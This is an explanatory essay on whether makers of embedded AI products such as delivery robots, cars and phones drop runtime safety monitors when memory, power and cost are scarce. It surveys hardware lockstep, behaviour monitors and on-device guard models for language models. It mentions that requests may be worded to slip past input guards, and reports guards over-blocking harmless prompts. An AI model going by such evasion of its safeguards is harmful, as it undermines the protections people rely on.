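# Will runtime oversight be dropped where compute and power are scarce?

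## What runtime oversight does and what it competes for

Runtime oversight means checking a system while it operates, with the power to warn, restrict or stop it. The hardware or software that does the checking is called a monitor. Engineers used monitors long before neural networks, such as the watchdog timer, which resets a part of a computer that has hung. Monitors are harder to fit into embedded AI products, such as cars, robots, appliances and phones, which run an AI model on their own built-in computer. A company that runs its model in a data centre can make room for a monitor by adding machines. A car or a robot leaves the factory with one set of chips and one power supply, so a monitor takes memory, energy and processing time from the product's other functions.

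Suppose a company makes a low-cost robot that delivers groceries along pavements. Its computer draws 10 watts and has 4 GB of memory, and a neural network steers the robot from camera images. The robot and its figures are fictional, but the company faces ordinary trade-offs.

### Testing, monitoring and log review

The maker would test this robot before selling it and would probably read its logs afterwards, but neither activity is runtime oversight. Testing happens before the public is at risk, but it covers only situations that the tester has thought of or happened to record. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, argue that tests cannot cover every unusual case and that retraining a network for each new type of failure is impractical once the product is in use. They recommend monitors as a complement to testing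 and say that monitors cannot replace it. That seems right, because if the camera network failed every ten metres, even a perfect monitor could only stop the robot each time.

Log review comes too late to prevent the events recorded in the log. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, separates scheduled evaluation of accumulated data from real-time evaluation, and adds hybrid designs that do both. If the robot misses a kerb, a runtime monitor has to act before the wheel goes over, while an engineer who reads the log days later can still improve the next software version.

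*CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating how well safety-relevant AI components perform, describes runtime monitoring as a loop. The monitor observes the system and its environment, checks the readings against safety constraints, and triggers a countermeasure when the system might violate one. The countermeasure can be mild or drastic; a delivery robot, for example, could beep, slow down or brake. Most such monitors give only a yes-or-no signal and don't estimate how likely a failure is.

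### What a monitor can watch

Some monitors check the hardware. *PEEK* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement called lockstep, in which two copies of a processor core run the same instructions and a comparator compares their outputs at every clock cycle. Renesas and Arm both sell small processors that work this way. Lockstep is a form of redundancy, which means having a second part that can do or check the work of the first. With only two cores, a mismatch shows that something has gone wrong but not which core is at fault, so the product cannot simply carry on with the healthy one.

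When a monitor finds a fault, the product can go to a safe state, such as standing still or returning control to the driver. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, the response has to finish within a set time, which Wang and colleagues put on the order of milliseconds. Which state is safe depends on where the product is, so a robot that can safely stand still on a pavement would need a different safe state on a tram crossing.

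Other monitors check an AI model's inputs and outputs. Apple's phones carry a language model of about 3 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), which app developers can use. Apple's engineers explain in *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) that guardrails block harmful requests to this model and also check its answers, because someone may word a request so that it gets past the input check. A monitor can also read the activity inside a network, although Schotschneider and colleagues warn that this often takes a lot of computation.

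A monitor may also watch the human user. Since 7 July 2026, every new car and van in the EU has had to include a system that warns a distracted driver, as the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) announced. The warning must come after at most 6 seconds of looking away at 20 to 49 km/h, and after at most 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, according to *Eyes On* in the trade magazine Collision Repair Mag. Carmakers may choose the technology and don't have to use a driver-facing camera. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) covers only long visual distraction for now, and cites the immaturity of the technology as one reason. It defines the system as one that warns the driver and does not include slowing the car in that definition.

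Finally, a monitor can check the surroundings against the conditions for which the maker designed the product, which engineers call the operational design domain. The California DMV requires makers of automated cars to identify this domain and to describe common conditions in which the vehicle cannot operate. Such a limit helps only if the car can detect when it applies. Mercedes-Benz, for example, equipped its Drive Pilot system with a wetness sensor in the wheel well. For the delivery robot, a cheap light sensor could serve a similar purpose if the maker had trained the camera network only on daytime images. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that performance may drop outside the domain without necessarily creating a safety problem. They also note that a network can fail on inputs well inside it,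 so a check on the surroundings cannot replace a check on the model.

### Random hardware faults and functional insufficiencies

A random hardware fault is a physical fault, such as a flipped bit or a broken circuit, that occurs at a rate engineers can estimate. Cosmic rays are one cause of flipped bits, according to the glossary in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*. The rate is usually measured in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. Suppose a part in the delivery robot has a rate of 100 FIT, and 10,000 robots each run 3,000 hours a year. The fleet runs 30 million hours a year, so the maker should expect about three such failures in that time.

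A functional insufficiency is a wrong output from hardware and software that work as built. The standard example is a camera network that misses a pedestrian. How often it misses one depends on the streets, the weather and what people are wearing, and parts catalogues don't list this rate.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser). Dead camera pixels and a lidar laser that has lost power are faults under ISO 26262. Fog that scatters the laser light falls under a separate standard, ISO 21448. The paper's taxonomy has a separate category for combined faults, which often mix the two kinds. ISO 26262 also covers systematic faults, such as a software bug present in every unit sold.

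Possenti and colleagues use terms from ISO 26262 that help show where a monitor can intervene. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a part fail. It may produce an error, a difference between a computed value and the correct one, and the error may lead to a failure, when the part stops behaving as its designers intended. In the robot, a bit flip in memory is a fault, the resulting wrong steering angle is an error, and leaving the pavement is a failure. A monitor that catches the wrong angle in time prevents the failure. When the camera network misses a pedestrian in good light, no component has broken, so a monitor that looks for broken components won't detect the miss.

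If a network fails to detect a pedestrian in an image, two healthy cores running it in lockstep will both miss the pedestrian. Their outputs agree, so the comparator raises no alarm. A maker can therefore spend heavily on hardware monitors and still have no protection against the mistakes people usually worry about in an AI product.

The standards deliberately treat the two problems separately. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from functional insufficiencies and excludes faults that fall under ISO 26262. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) reports that they are separated because functional insufficiencies need different measures, but criticises the extra effort of keeping two sets of safety documents consistent.

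ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. The grade depends on how severe a hazard is, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it. Below A is "QM", for quality management, which is not an ASIL. A network with a lenient grade can still make dangerous mistakes. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the example of a perception module rated only QM that fails to identify objects on the road, creating a hazard without any hardware failure.

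### Driver assistance and conditional automation

How much a car needs to monitor itself depends on what its maker expects of the driver. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, sets out the scale in its summary *Levels of Automation*. At Level 2, called driver assistance, the system continuously helps with both steering and speed, but the human remains fully responsible for driving and must supervise. At Level 3, called conditional automation, the system handles all aspects of driving, and the human must be available to take over when the system can no longer operate.

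At Level 2 the driver is in effect the backup, so the maker does not have to pay for one. This works only while the driver is attentive, which gives the distraction warning much of its value. At Level 3 the driver may need time to take over, so the car needs duplicate hardware to keep driving in the meantime. Mercedes-Benz built Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, with redundant steering, brakes and electrical supply, so that the car can still manoeuvre and hand over safely if one of them fails. Parts of the sensor system were also redundant, according to Mercedes-Benz's *Redundancy for safe conditionally automated driving* (2022). The delivery robot has nobody on board, so its maker must supply the backup or do without one.

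### The scarce resources

Chip area and energy tend to rise together. Wang and colleagues report that lockstep takes more than twice the area and power of a single core. Energy also turns into heat, which a small sealed case sheds slowly, so a bigger battery alone would not let the robot's computer draw more than its 10 watts.

Memory is a stricter limit, because software either fits or it doesn't. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues mention limited memory as a reason designers may have to give up the most accurate network even for the main task. If the robot's operating system and maps fill 2 GB and the camera network fills 1.5 GB, leaving 0.5 GB free, there is room for a small program that rejects dark or blurred images but not for a second camera network of the same size to check the first.

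Response time is scarce because safety depends on acting early. A monitor that must approve each steering command delays it. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels another 15 centimetres during a 100-millisecond delay. A monitor that runs alongside the camera network avoids that delay but may still compete with the network for the processor. Xu and colleagues describe control tasks missing their deadlines when too many tasks share one processor. Cars have the same problem on a larger scale. In *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*, Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026) describe braking, perception and entertainment software that shares hardware and must therefore be kept strictly separate.

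Runtime oversight adds to the cost of parts in each unit and to the cost of engineering. A two-euro sensor adds €200,000 to the cost of 100,000 robots. Engineering work costs roughly the same however many units the maker sells, so it adds most to the cost per unit in small production runs. Andreasyan and colleagues argue that engineering activities dominate the cost of functional safety in cars: analysing how parts fail, injecting faults on purpose, documenting the safety case, and repeating some of this after software updates. This is an informed judgement, since theirs is a perspective paper and they have not yet calibrated their cost model against industry figures. If they are right, a monitor can be expensive even if it needs no extra chip.

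### Three ways of dropping oversight

A maker can leave a monitor out of the design. A delivery robot, for example, might ship with its camera network and nothing to check it, because a second sensor would have raised the price. No alarm or log entry would reveal the omission, so an outsider would have to compare the robot with a competing product, or with a rule that requires the monitor, to notice it.

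A product can also stop running its monitor temporarily while in use. Xu and colleagues describe two common policies for a task that overruns its deadline. The scheduler (the software that allocates processor time) either kills the late job and starts the next on schedule, or lets the late job finish and skips the next one. They are writing about control tasks, but a scheduler can treat a monitor the same way. If a crowded street slows the robot's camera network, the computer may skip the check on that network's output for several frames and resume it when the load falls. An engineer set the order of priority months earlier, perhaps without considering crowded streets.

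The third possibility is to weaken the monitor after sale, through an update or a user setting. If customers complain that the robot stops too often, the maker can send out an update that raises the threshold for braking, or give shop owners a menu option that turns the check off. The hardware stays the same, but a safety assessment from before the sale no longer describes the product in use. An update to other software can also leave too little memory for a monitor. If a new camera network needs 2 GB where the old one needed 1.5, it takes the last free half-gigabyte, and the program that rejected dark and blurred images has to be shrunk or removed.

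## What a monitor costs in chip area, energy, memory and delay

The chip area, energy, memory and delay that a monitor adds depend heavily on what it has to catch. A circuit that detects nearly every flipped bit in a processor can double the processor's size, while a program that blocks most harmful questions to a phone's chatbot can have less than a hundredth of the chatbot's parameters. Researchers rarely measure all four together, and some measure the overhead carefully but not the protection.

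### Duplicating and hardening circuits

Lockstep duplicates a whole circuit, which adds 100% to its area, and the logic that compares the two copies adds more. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues, 2024) puts that extra logic at 7% to 14%, depending on the version of the chip. The Ethos-U55 is a small neural-network processor that chipmakers build into products such as wearables and security cameras.

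The team wanted to know whether this processor could meet ASIL D, the strictest grade, without duplicating everything. They simulated the circuit running a neural network, flipped one bit at a random moment and let the run finish. If the network gave a wrong answer without crashing, they counted it as a silent error. They did this more than 2 million times for each of three networks, two that classify images and one that recognises speech.

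Some parts of the processor were much more sensitive than others, and a part's size did not reliably predict its sensitivity. The traversal unit, which sends data to the multipliers in the right order, was the most vulnerable. The activation unit has almost the same area but caused far fewer silent errors, because the network's calculations tend to absorb small errors there.

Tyagi and colleagues therefore duplicated only the traversal unit and the weight decoder, which fetches the network's parameters. In the data-transfer controller and the multiplier array, they replaced the flip-flops, which each hold one bit, with hardened ones that flip less easily. They report 38% extra area in the abstract, but their results section gives 53% as the lowest figure for a mixed design.

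The saving shrinks as the processor grows. For the largest of the four versions, the design that met the limit with the least extra area still duplicated five of the six blocks. Adding 15% more area cut the error rate sharply, but reaching ASIL D took about another 30%. The unprotected processor already met the looser limits that the team used for ASIL B and C, so a maker who needs only those grades could omit the duplication.

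The study misprints the failure limit for the smallest version of the neural processor. The team allows a whole car chip 10 failures per billion hours under ASIL D and gives the neural processor a share of that limit in proportion to its area. The smallest version's share is 0.12, so its limit should be 1.2 failures per billion hours, but the paper prints 0.12. The mistake looks harmless because the team compared its results with a limit of one silent error in 10 million billion runs of 0.3 milliseconds each, which works out at 1.2 per billion hours.

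The study covers only momentary faults and assumes that other safeguards protect the memory. Tyagi and colleagues were not free to share their power results, so the design's energy use is unknown.

### Watching how the network behaves

A monitor can also check whether a network behaves normally, which takes much less hardware than repeating its work. In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) built a circuit that checks eight numbers after each inference (one run of the network on one input). These include the image's contrast, the largest value inside one layer and the network's confidence in its answer. They worked out the normal range of each number for each type of object from 50,000 training images. The circuit raises a flag when any number falls outside its range.

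The circuit takes up about 7% of the logic on a small reprogrammable chip and draws an estimated 151 milliwatts, which would be 1.5% of the delivery robot's 10 watts. It decides within two clock cycles, or about 15 billionths of a second at its top speed. The prototype calculated the eight numbers in software on an ordinary processor, and the figure excludes that time, so the delay in a real product would be longer. Sateesan and Dushku leave measuring the total delay to future work.

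The monitor was tested on a small network that sorts images into ten classes, after random bits in the network's stored parameters were flipped. Of 18 damaged copies with 32-bit parameters, eight still worked as well as before, and the monitor flagged their inferences about as rarely as those of an undamaged network. The other ten lost between 50 and 74 percentage points of accuracy, and the monitor flagged 67% to 100% of their inferences. Rarely flagging harmless damage is useful, because a product that stopped for every flipped bit would often stop unnecessarily.

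The benefit may be smaller in products that store parameters as 8-bit integers, as many embedded products do to save memory. In that format, even 500 random bit flips barely hurt the network, so Sateesan and Dushku had too little damage to test the monitor on.

The monitor did much worse on unfamiliar inputs. It flagged 76% of images with severely altered contrast, but only 15% of images with severe artificial fog and 14% of photographs of house numbers, which the network had never learned to recognise. At 151 milliwatts, the monitor would give the robot's maker a good detector of corrupted parameters, but the maker would still need another way to detect fog.

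Adding protection doesn't always increase energy use. Kaczmarek (2026), in *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics*, tested a chip that uses power mainly when its artificial neurons fire. A first defence against manipulated inputs raised consumption from 48.2 to 51.4 microjoules per inference. Two further defences made the neurons fire less often, and consumption fell to 45.1 microjoules. These defences are part of the network, so a separate monitor may not bring the same saving.

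### Safety software on a large computer

NVIDIA's *Runtime Profile* gives figures for a more complete system. The company ran its Halos safety software during a forklift task with three cameras, on the same computer as the AI that interpreted the images. The software accounted for under 2% of the processor time in use, or 0.54% of the capacity of the computer's 14 processors.

It also used about 631 MB of memory on average, or about 0.5% of the memory on a host with 123 GB. On the delivery robot, it would use about 15% of the 4 GB, which is more than the half-gigabyte the robot has free. The robot's maker would have to shrink the camera network, buy more memory or leave the software out.

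The low processor figure is also a little misleading, because most of the image analysis ran on two dedicated vision processors, which it kept busy 46% and 24% of the time. A low-cost robot might not have such processors, and the analysis would then compete with the camera network. NVIDIA presents its figures as typical of a healthy system, not as guaranteed limits. The profile measures only resource use, not how many hazards the software catches.

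### Guard models for language models

A guard model is a separate classifier that screens a language model's inputs or outputs. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) presents one that runs on a phone and filters questions before they reach the language model.

Nakka and colleagues were worried about compression. Developers usually fit a language model on a phone by storing its parameters at lower precision, with 4 or 8 bits each. The team put plainly worded harmful questions to seven compressed models. Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM-2.5 answered between 84% and 98% of them, while Llama 3.2 answered under 3%. The team did not test the uncompressed versions, so compression may not be the cause. The three models may have had little training in refusing. In either case, a phone maker who chose one of those three would need a guard.

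With the guard in place, the same three models answered at most 12% of these questions. The guard has 15 million parameters and took about 135 milliseconds per question on average across three phones, but some questions took up to 480 milliseconds on the slowest phone. Nakka and colleagues give no memory figure, but 15 million parameters at four bytes each come to about 60 MB. A language model with 3 billion parameters takes about 1.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so the guard would add roughly 4% to the memory used.

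They also report that the guard filtered 94% of prompts correctly. Both test sets used for this figure contained only harmful requests, so a guard that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Guards for phones used more resources a year earlier. Meta's Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 (2024), a compressed version of a guard with about a billion parameters, took up about 440 MB. On an ordinary Android phone, it took up to 2.5 seconds to begin its verdict.

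Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained LEG, a guard that also marks the words that led to its verdict, in sizes of 22, 86 and 304 million parameters. They measured accuracy by F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a guard misses harmful prompts or flags harmless ones. On the WildGuardMix test, the largest LEG scored 87.7, against 88.9 for a guard with 7 billion parameters. They report that LEG needs less time and graphics memory than other guards.

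The smallest LEG was less reliable on unfamiliar material. After training on WildGuardMix, it scored 83.3 on that test but only 47.6 on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations. The largest LEG also dropped, to 61.7. A maker who picks the smallest guard to save memory should test it on the kind of questions the product's users ask.

Some developers have built guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. This is slow because the guard runs once for every word or part of a word it writes. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested whether the reasoning helps by training the same 1.24-billion-parameter model on the same examples in two ways, once to reason first and once to give only the verdict. The reasoning version scored an average F1 of 81.35, and the verdict-only version scored 81.42.

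Na also had the reasoning guard write its reasoning again for the same inputs, and the verdict changed in only about 5% of cases. The guard seems to determine its verdict early and then generate reasoning that supports it.

Na's own guard, LeanGuard, has 395 million parameters, gives only a verdict and scored 82.9. Na calculates that it needs about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning guard. On a robot, a guard that writes a hundred words before its verdict could miss the deadline for the next movement, though Na has not timed LeanGuard on such a device. Na also acknowledges that the tests may be too easy for reasoning to help, so a guard that has to apply complicated rules might still benefit from it.

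A guard can even save time if it stops a request before the language model starts writing. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) put checks before and after a 4-billion-parameter model and sent it 400 harmful prompts. The average request took 297 milliseconds with the checks and 2,465 without them. When the team removed the first check and kept the later ones, the average rose to 4,008 milliseconds. One of the later checks is slow because it has the model write several more answers and compares them. Harmless prompts don't get the time saving, because they pass the first check and still have to go through the later ones.

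### The cost of false alarms

False alarms can cost a maker more than the monitor's hardware does. If the delivery robot's camera network processes 10 images per second, it makes 36,000 inferences an hour. At the false-alarm rate that Sateesan and Dushku measured, 1.03% per inference, the monitor would raise about 370 false flags an hour. A robot that stopped for each flag would stop about every ten seconds and make little progress.

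Sateesan and Dushku's circuit therefore sounds an alarm only if it has flagged at least two of the last three inferences. If the false flags are independent and each has probability p, the chance of a false alarm in any window of three inferences is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 0.0103, about 3.2 in 10,000 windows would set off the alarm, or about 11 in an hour of 36,000 inferences. Some of these windows overlap and belong to the same event, so the robot would make about eight separate stops an hour. If each stop lasts 30 seconds, the robot loses about four minutes of every hour.

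Sateesan and Dushku calculate that a stricter rule, which requires flags on four of the last six inferences, would give one false alarm per 9.2 million inferences. For the robot, that is one every 256 hours, or about 12 a year if it runs for 3,000 hours. A fleet of 10,000 robots would still make about 117,000 unnecessary stops a year. If a remote operator spends five minutes on each, the stops would take about 9,800 hours of work, or roughly six full-time jobs.

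The stricter four-of-six rule is also slower to detect real faults. For the harmful fault that was hardest to detect, it has a 93.6% chance of raising the alarm within twelve inferences, compared with at least 99% for the two-of-three rule. Twelve inferences take 1.2 seconds, and the robot travels 1.8 metres in that time.

The real number of stops would probably be higher, because successive images from a moving camera look alike. An odd shadow that causes one false flag is likely to cause several in a row, and a rule that counts flags would then filter out fewer false ones. Sateesan and Dushku say a maker would have to test the rule on recordings in their original order.

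Guard models also block harmless prompts. Zhou and colleagues tested a language model with and without their checks on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. The checks raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 69% to 88%, but lowered the share of harmless prompts allowed from 98.5% to 89.5%. A user who is refused on about one ordinary question in ten may well look for a way to turn the checks off.

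A maker who wants few false alarms may have to accept many misses. When Na set the threshold to flag only 1% of harmless items, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful ones and a reasoning guard caught 10.1%. A maker who compared only their average F1 scores would miss this gap, because those differ by less than one point.

### When cost is an obstacle

These monitors do different jobs, so a ranking by cost alone would be misleading.

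| Monitor | What it checks | Cost | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full duplication of the Ethos-U55 (Tyagi and colleagues) | Flipped bits in the processor's logic | About 100% extra area, plus 7–14% for comparing | Assumed to catch every such fault |
| Selective protection of the Ethos-U55 (Tyagi and colleagues) | Flipped bits in the processor's logic | 38% extra area (abstract) or 53% (results); power not disclosed | Meets the ASIL D limit for momentary faults |
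| TERMon (Sateesan and Dushku) | Behaviour of a small image network | 151 mW (estimated); two clock cycles, without calculating the eight numbers; 1.03% false alarms | Flags 67–100% of inferences by badly damaged networks, 14% of unfamiliar photographs |
| Halos (NVIDIA) | Three cameras in a forklift task | Under 2% of processor time in use; 631 MB; 46% and 24% of two vision processors | Not reported |
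| LiteLMGuard (Nakka and colleagues) | Questions to a phone's language model | About 135 ms; 15 million parameters (about 60 MB) | Cuts unsafe answers by at least 87% on average |
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 (2024) | Questions and answers | About 440 MB; up to 2.5 s before the verdict begins | Similar to the uncompressed version |
| LEG (Islam and Surdeanu) | Questions | 22 to 304 million parameters | F1 of 87.7 on WildGuardMix for the largest size |
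| LeanGuard (Na) | Questions and answers | 395 million parameters; about a hundredth of a reasoning guard's computing work | Average F1 of 82.9; catches 44.8% at 1% false alarms |
| SAFESHIELD (Zhou and colleagues) | Questions and answers | Blocks 10.5% of harmless prompts | Blocks 88% of harmful prompts |

Memory is the most likely obstacle in a cheap product. A guard the size of LiteLMGuard would fit easily into the robot's free half-gigabyte. LeanGuard would need about 790 MB at two bytes per parameter, so it would fit only if the maker compressed it to one byte per parameter. The maker would then have to check that it still worked. On NVIDIA's forklift computer, either guard would take up less than 1% of the memory.

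Energy matters less for the robot than for smaller devices. TERMon draws 151 milliwatts, which is about 1.5% of the robot's 10-watt budget but more than the whole budget of a wearable that runs on 100 milliwatts. A special-purpose chip might need less power than the prototype's reprogrammable one, but designing it pays off only for a maker who sells many units.

Whether a delay matters depends on what the product does during it. A chatbot user will hardly notice 135 milliseconds, but the robot moves 20 centimetres in that time. Extra chip area is a serious expense mainly for products that need ASIL D, and manufacturers that buy finished chips pay for it in the chip price.

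The robot's maker could therefore add a monitor for corrupted parameters, but adding one that catches missed pedestrians would be much harder. TERMon fails to detect most unfamiliar images, and a second camera network would not fit in the robot's memory.

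## Why a maker might cut a monitor: the argument and the objections to it

Some monitors are small enough to fit into almost any product, so lack of room can't be the only reason a maker leaves one out. The commercial argument for leaving it out has five premises:

1. A monitor uses money, memory, energy and engineering time that could go to features or a lower price.
2. It prevents rare accidents, and people other than the maker bear part of the cost of those accidents.
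3. Buyers cannot see whether a product has the monitor.
4. Rivals who omit the monitor can charge less for what looks like the same product.
5. No rule forbids leaving it out.

If all five premises hold, makers will tend to cut the monitor, even when it is worth more to society than it costs. But each premise is open to a serious objection, and the objections are stronger for some products than others.

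### A monitor that costs $8

Suppose a company sells a million delivery robots and could fit each one with a monitor for $8. Over the life of the fleet, the monitors would prevent two accidents. Each accident would cost the company $3 million, mostly in compensation and legal fees, and society $15 million in total, including the company's share. These figures are fictional too.

The monitors cost $8 million and save the company $6 million in accident costs, so the company gains $2 million by leaving them out. Society saves the $8 million but bears $30 million in accident costs, a net loss of $22 million.

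It would not take much to reverse the company's choice. The company would fit the monitor if the part cost less than $6, or if each accident cost it more than $4 million. The risk of a recall could also tip the balance. If leaving out the monitor leads to a recall with probability p, and the recall costs R, then the omission pays only while

pR < $2 million

| Type of recall | Cost for a million robots | Probability above which cutting no longer pays |
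|---|---|---|
| Software download, $1 per robot | $1 million | None: even a certain recall costs less than the saving |
| Workshop visit, $20 per robot | $20 million | 10% |
| New part, $100 per robot | $100 million | 2% |

The threat of a recall therefore deters a company more from leaving out a sensor than from switching off a monitoring program. The company could restore the program with an update, but adding the sensor later would mean installing a million of them.

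Two accidents is an average, and if accidents happen independently, the company has a 14% chance of seeing none. A smaller maker with 100,000 robots would expect 0.2 accidents and have an 82% chance of seeing none. It would probably save $800,000 and conclude that the monitor had been unnecessary. But a single accident would cost it $3 million, so a cautious owner might pay for the monitor as insurance.

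### Shared hardware and falling prices

A monitor need not take much away from the robot's features if it shares their hardware. The robot may already have a processor core that is idle most of the time. If sharing cut the monitor's cost from $8 to $3, the company would lose $3 million by leaving it out.

However, sharing makes the monitor easier to remove later, because the company can reassign the idle core to a new feature without redesigning the robot.

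False alarms may cost more than the part itself. At the false-alarm rate worked out earlier, a fleet of 10,000 robots would keep about six people busy dealing with unnecessary stops. If each person costs $50,000 a year, the false alarms cost $30 per robot per year, so a company might remove even a monitor that cost nothing to install.

Falling computer prices are another reason to doubt the first premise, because a monitor that costs $8 today might cost $4 in a few years. But AI models and other software have tended to grow along with the hardware. The average car used 90 GB of memory and storage in 2023, and the chipmaker Micron expected 278 GB in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI memory shortage is now increasing the price of cars*. As long as a bigger camera network makes a better product, the maker has another use for a spare gigabyte. A simple check for dark images becomes cheaper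 relative to the rest of the robot, but a monitor that has to keep up with the camera network will probably grow with it.

Chip prices don't always fall, either. Analysts at S&P Global wrote in 2026 that carmakers can no longer assume chips will get cheaper over time, because AI data centres compete for the same factories.

### Who pays for the accidents

Liability law is meant to make a company pay for the harm it causes. If the robot maker had to pay the full $15 million for each accident, leaving out the monitor would cost it $30 million, so it would spend the $8 million to include it.

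In practice the company may pay much less. An injured pedestrian would have to show that the missing monitor led to the injury, perhaps using logs that the company controls. A small company might go bankrupt before paying. Delay also makes the cost look smaller. If the accidents happen five years after the sale and the company discounts future costs by 10% a year, the $6 million is worth about $3.7 million on the day it decides. The apparent saving from cutting the monitor then rises from $2 million to $4.3 million.

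### What buyers can see

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), whose title refers to bad cars, shows that trade can stop when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. In its example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart. At a price p, owners offer only cars of quality p or less, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers value a car of that quality at 3p/4, which is less than p whatever the price, so nobody buys a car.

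The same reasoning applies to the $8 monitor. Suppose buyers value it at $12, because it also protects their goods, but cannot tell which robots have it. If half the robots have one, buyers will pay $6 extra for any robot. A maker who fits the monitor spends $8 and receives the same extra $6 as a rival who leaves it out. As more makers leave it out, the extra amount shrinks towards zero. Buyers and makers would both have been better off if every robot had a monitor and sold for an extra $10.

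Akerlof's theory predicts that makers will spend too little on qualities buyers cannot check. It doesn't predict that the whole robot market will collapse, since buyers can judge a robot's speed and range fairly well. It also doesn't account for harm to pedestrians. In Akerlof's example, poor quality harms only the buyer, so better information would solve the problem. But a shop owner who knew which robots had the monitor might still choose a cheaper one without it, because the monitor mostly protects other people.

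Akerlof describes several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, licensing and brand names. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying elsewhere next time. If the robot company earns $50 per robot, losing 40,000 sales would wipe out its $2 million saving, and one widely reported accident might lose it that many. But with two accidents among a million robots, hardly any customers learn from experience that the monitor is missing. The company's reputation suffers for leaving it out only if an investigator or journalist finds out.

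The company could also advertise the monitor. If it could then raise the price by more than $2 per robot without losing sales, fitting the monitor would be profitable. But a rival could advertise a much weaker monitor in the same words. Even published figures can mislead buyers if the test was too easy, as it was for the phone guard LiteLMGuard. Independent safety ratings help because buyers can compare products without understanding the tests.

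### Whether $8 matters to a competitor

Competition could force a maker to cut the monitor, even though few customers would switch to another robot to save $8. A rival that leaves out the monitor could use the money and memory for a feature that customers do notice, such as better navigation.

Small savings also matter where profits are thin. China's vehicle makers earned a margin of only 1.5% in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Rising Memory, Chip Prices Eat Into China's Auto Industry Profits*. The average electric or hybrid car there sold for 154,000 yuan in October, so that margin is roughly 2,300 yuan, or $350, per car. An $8 monitor would take about 2% of that. Twenty parts at $8 each would take nearly half, so a manager under pressure to save money would probably question all twenty.

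### What the rules already require

The premise that no rule forbids leaving out a monitor is weakest for cars. S&P Global points out that regulations, especially in Europe, require many driver-assistance features, and that safety ratings strongly encourage others. A maker who leaves out a required feature may be unable to sell the car, which matters far more than saving $8.

Such a rule may still leave the monitor optional. A law can require a car to brake for pedestrians without requiring a second system that checks the camera network. A delivery robot or a phone may face fewer requirements than a car.

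Tesla's chip plans suggest that the safeguards a chip needs depend on the product it goes into. The company designed its AI5 and AI6 chips mainly for its humanoid robot, Optimus, and for data centres, and is now considering how to adapt them for cars. The chips may need extra safeguards because cars have stricter safety demands, according to a report by The Information summarised in *消息称因内存带宽问题，特斯拉取消AI4.5车载AI芯片* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家). The summary doesn't specify these safeguards, so it's unclear whether they include monitors.

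### Drift without a decision

The five premises describe a company that weighs benefits and drawbacks. A company can also lose its monitors without anyone weighing them up. The safety researcher Rasmussen argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that organisations tend to drift towards accidents while their staff do ordinary work.

He pictured work as movement within a space with three boundaries, beyond which the company fails economically, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers push for lower costs, and staff look for ways to save effort. As people try out small changes in how they work, these pressures move them away from the first two boundaries and towards the safety boundary.

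Having several layers of protection does not stop this drift and can hide it. When someone weakens one layer, the others still work and nothing visible happens. Rasmussen therefore expected such layers to deteriorate wherever the pressure to cut costs dominates. He used the ferry disaster at Zeebrugge as an example. People responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each tried to save money or time, and none could see how their decisions combined.

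Something similar could happen to the delivery robot. One engineer raises the braking threshold, another runs the image check on every third frame to save energy, and a third gives some of the monitor's memory to the maps. Each assumes that the other protections still work as designed. Together, the three changes remove most of the runtime oversight, though nobody decided to remove it.

Rasmussen's theory predicts that protection will weaken gradually, especially where layers overlap and money is tight. It doesn't predict how quickly, or which monitor will be cut first, and it barely applies to a monitor that was never in the design. Applying the theory to a robot's memory budget also extends it beyond the hazardous workplaces Rasmussen studied. Much of his evidence comes from investigations of disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. Organisations that resisted the same pressures had no disaster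 to investigate, so it's hard to tell how common this weakening is.

Rasmussen was also sceptical of some obvious remedies. Safety campaigns counteract cost pressure only while they continue. If a company widens its safety margin, people tend to use up the extra room. He thought it more promising to make the limits of safe operation explicit and visible to the people who work near them. For the robot, that might mean a fixed memory allowance for the monitor and an automatic warning whenever an engineer exceeds it.

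### The memory shortage of 2026

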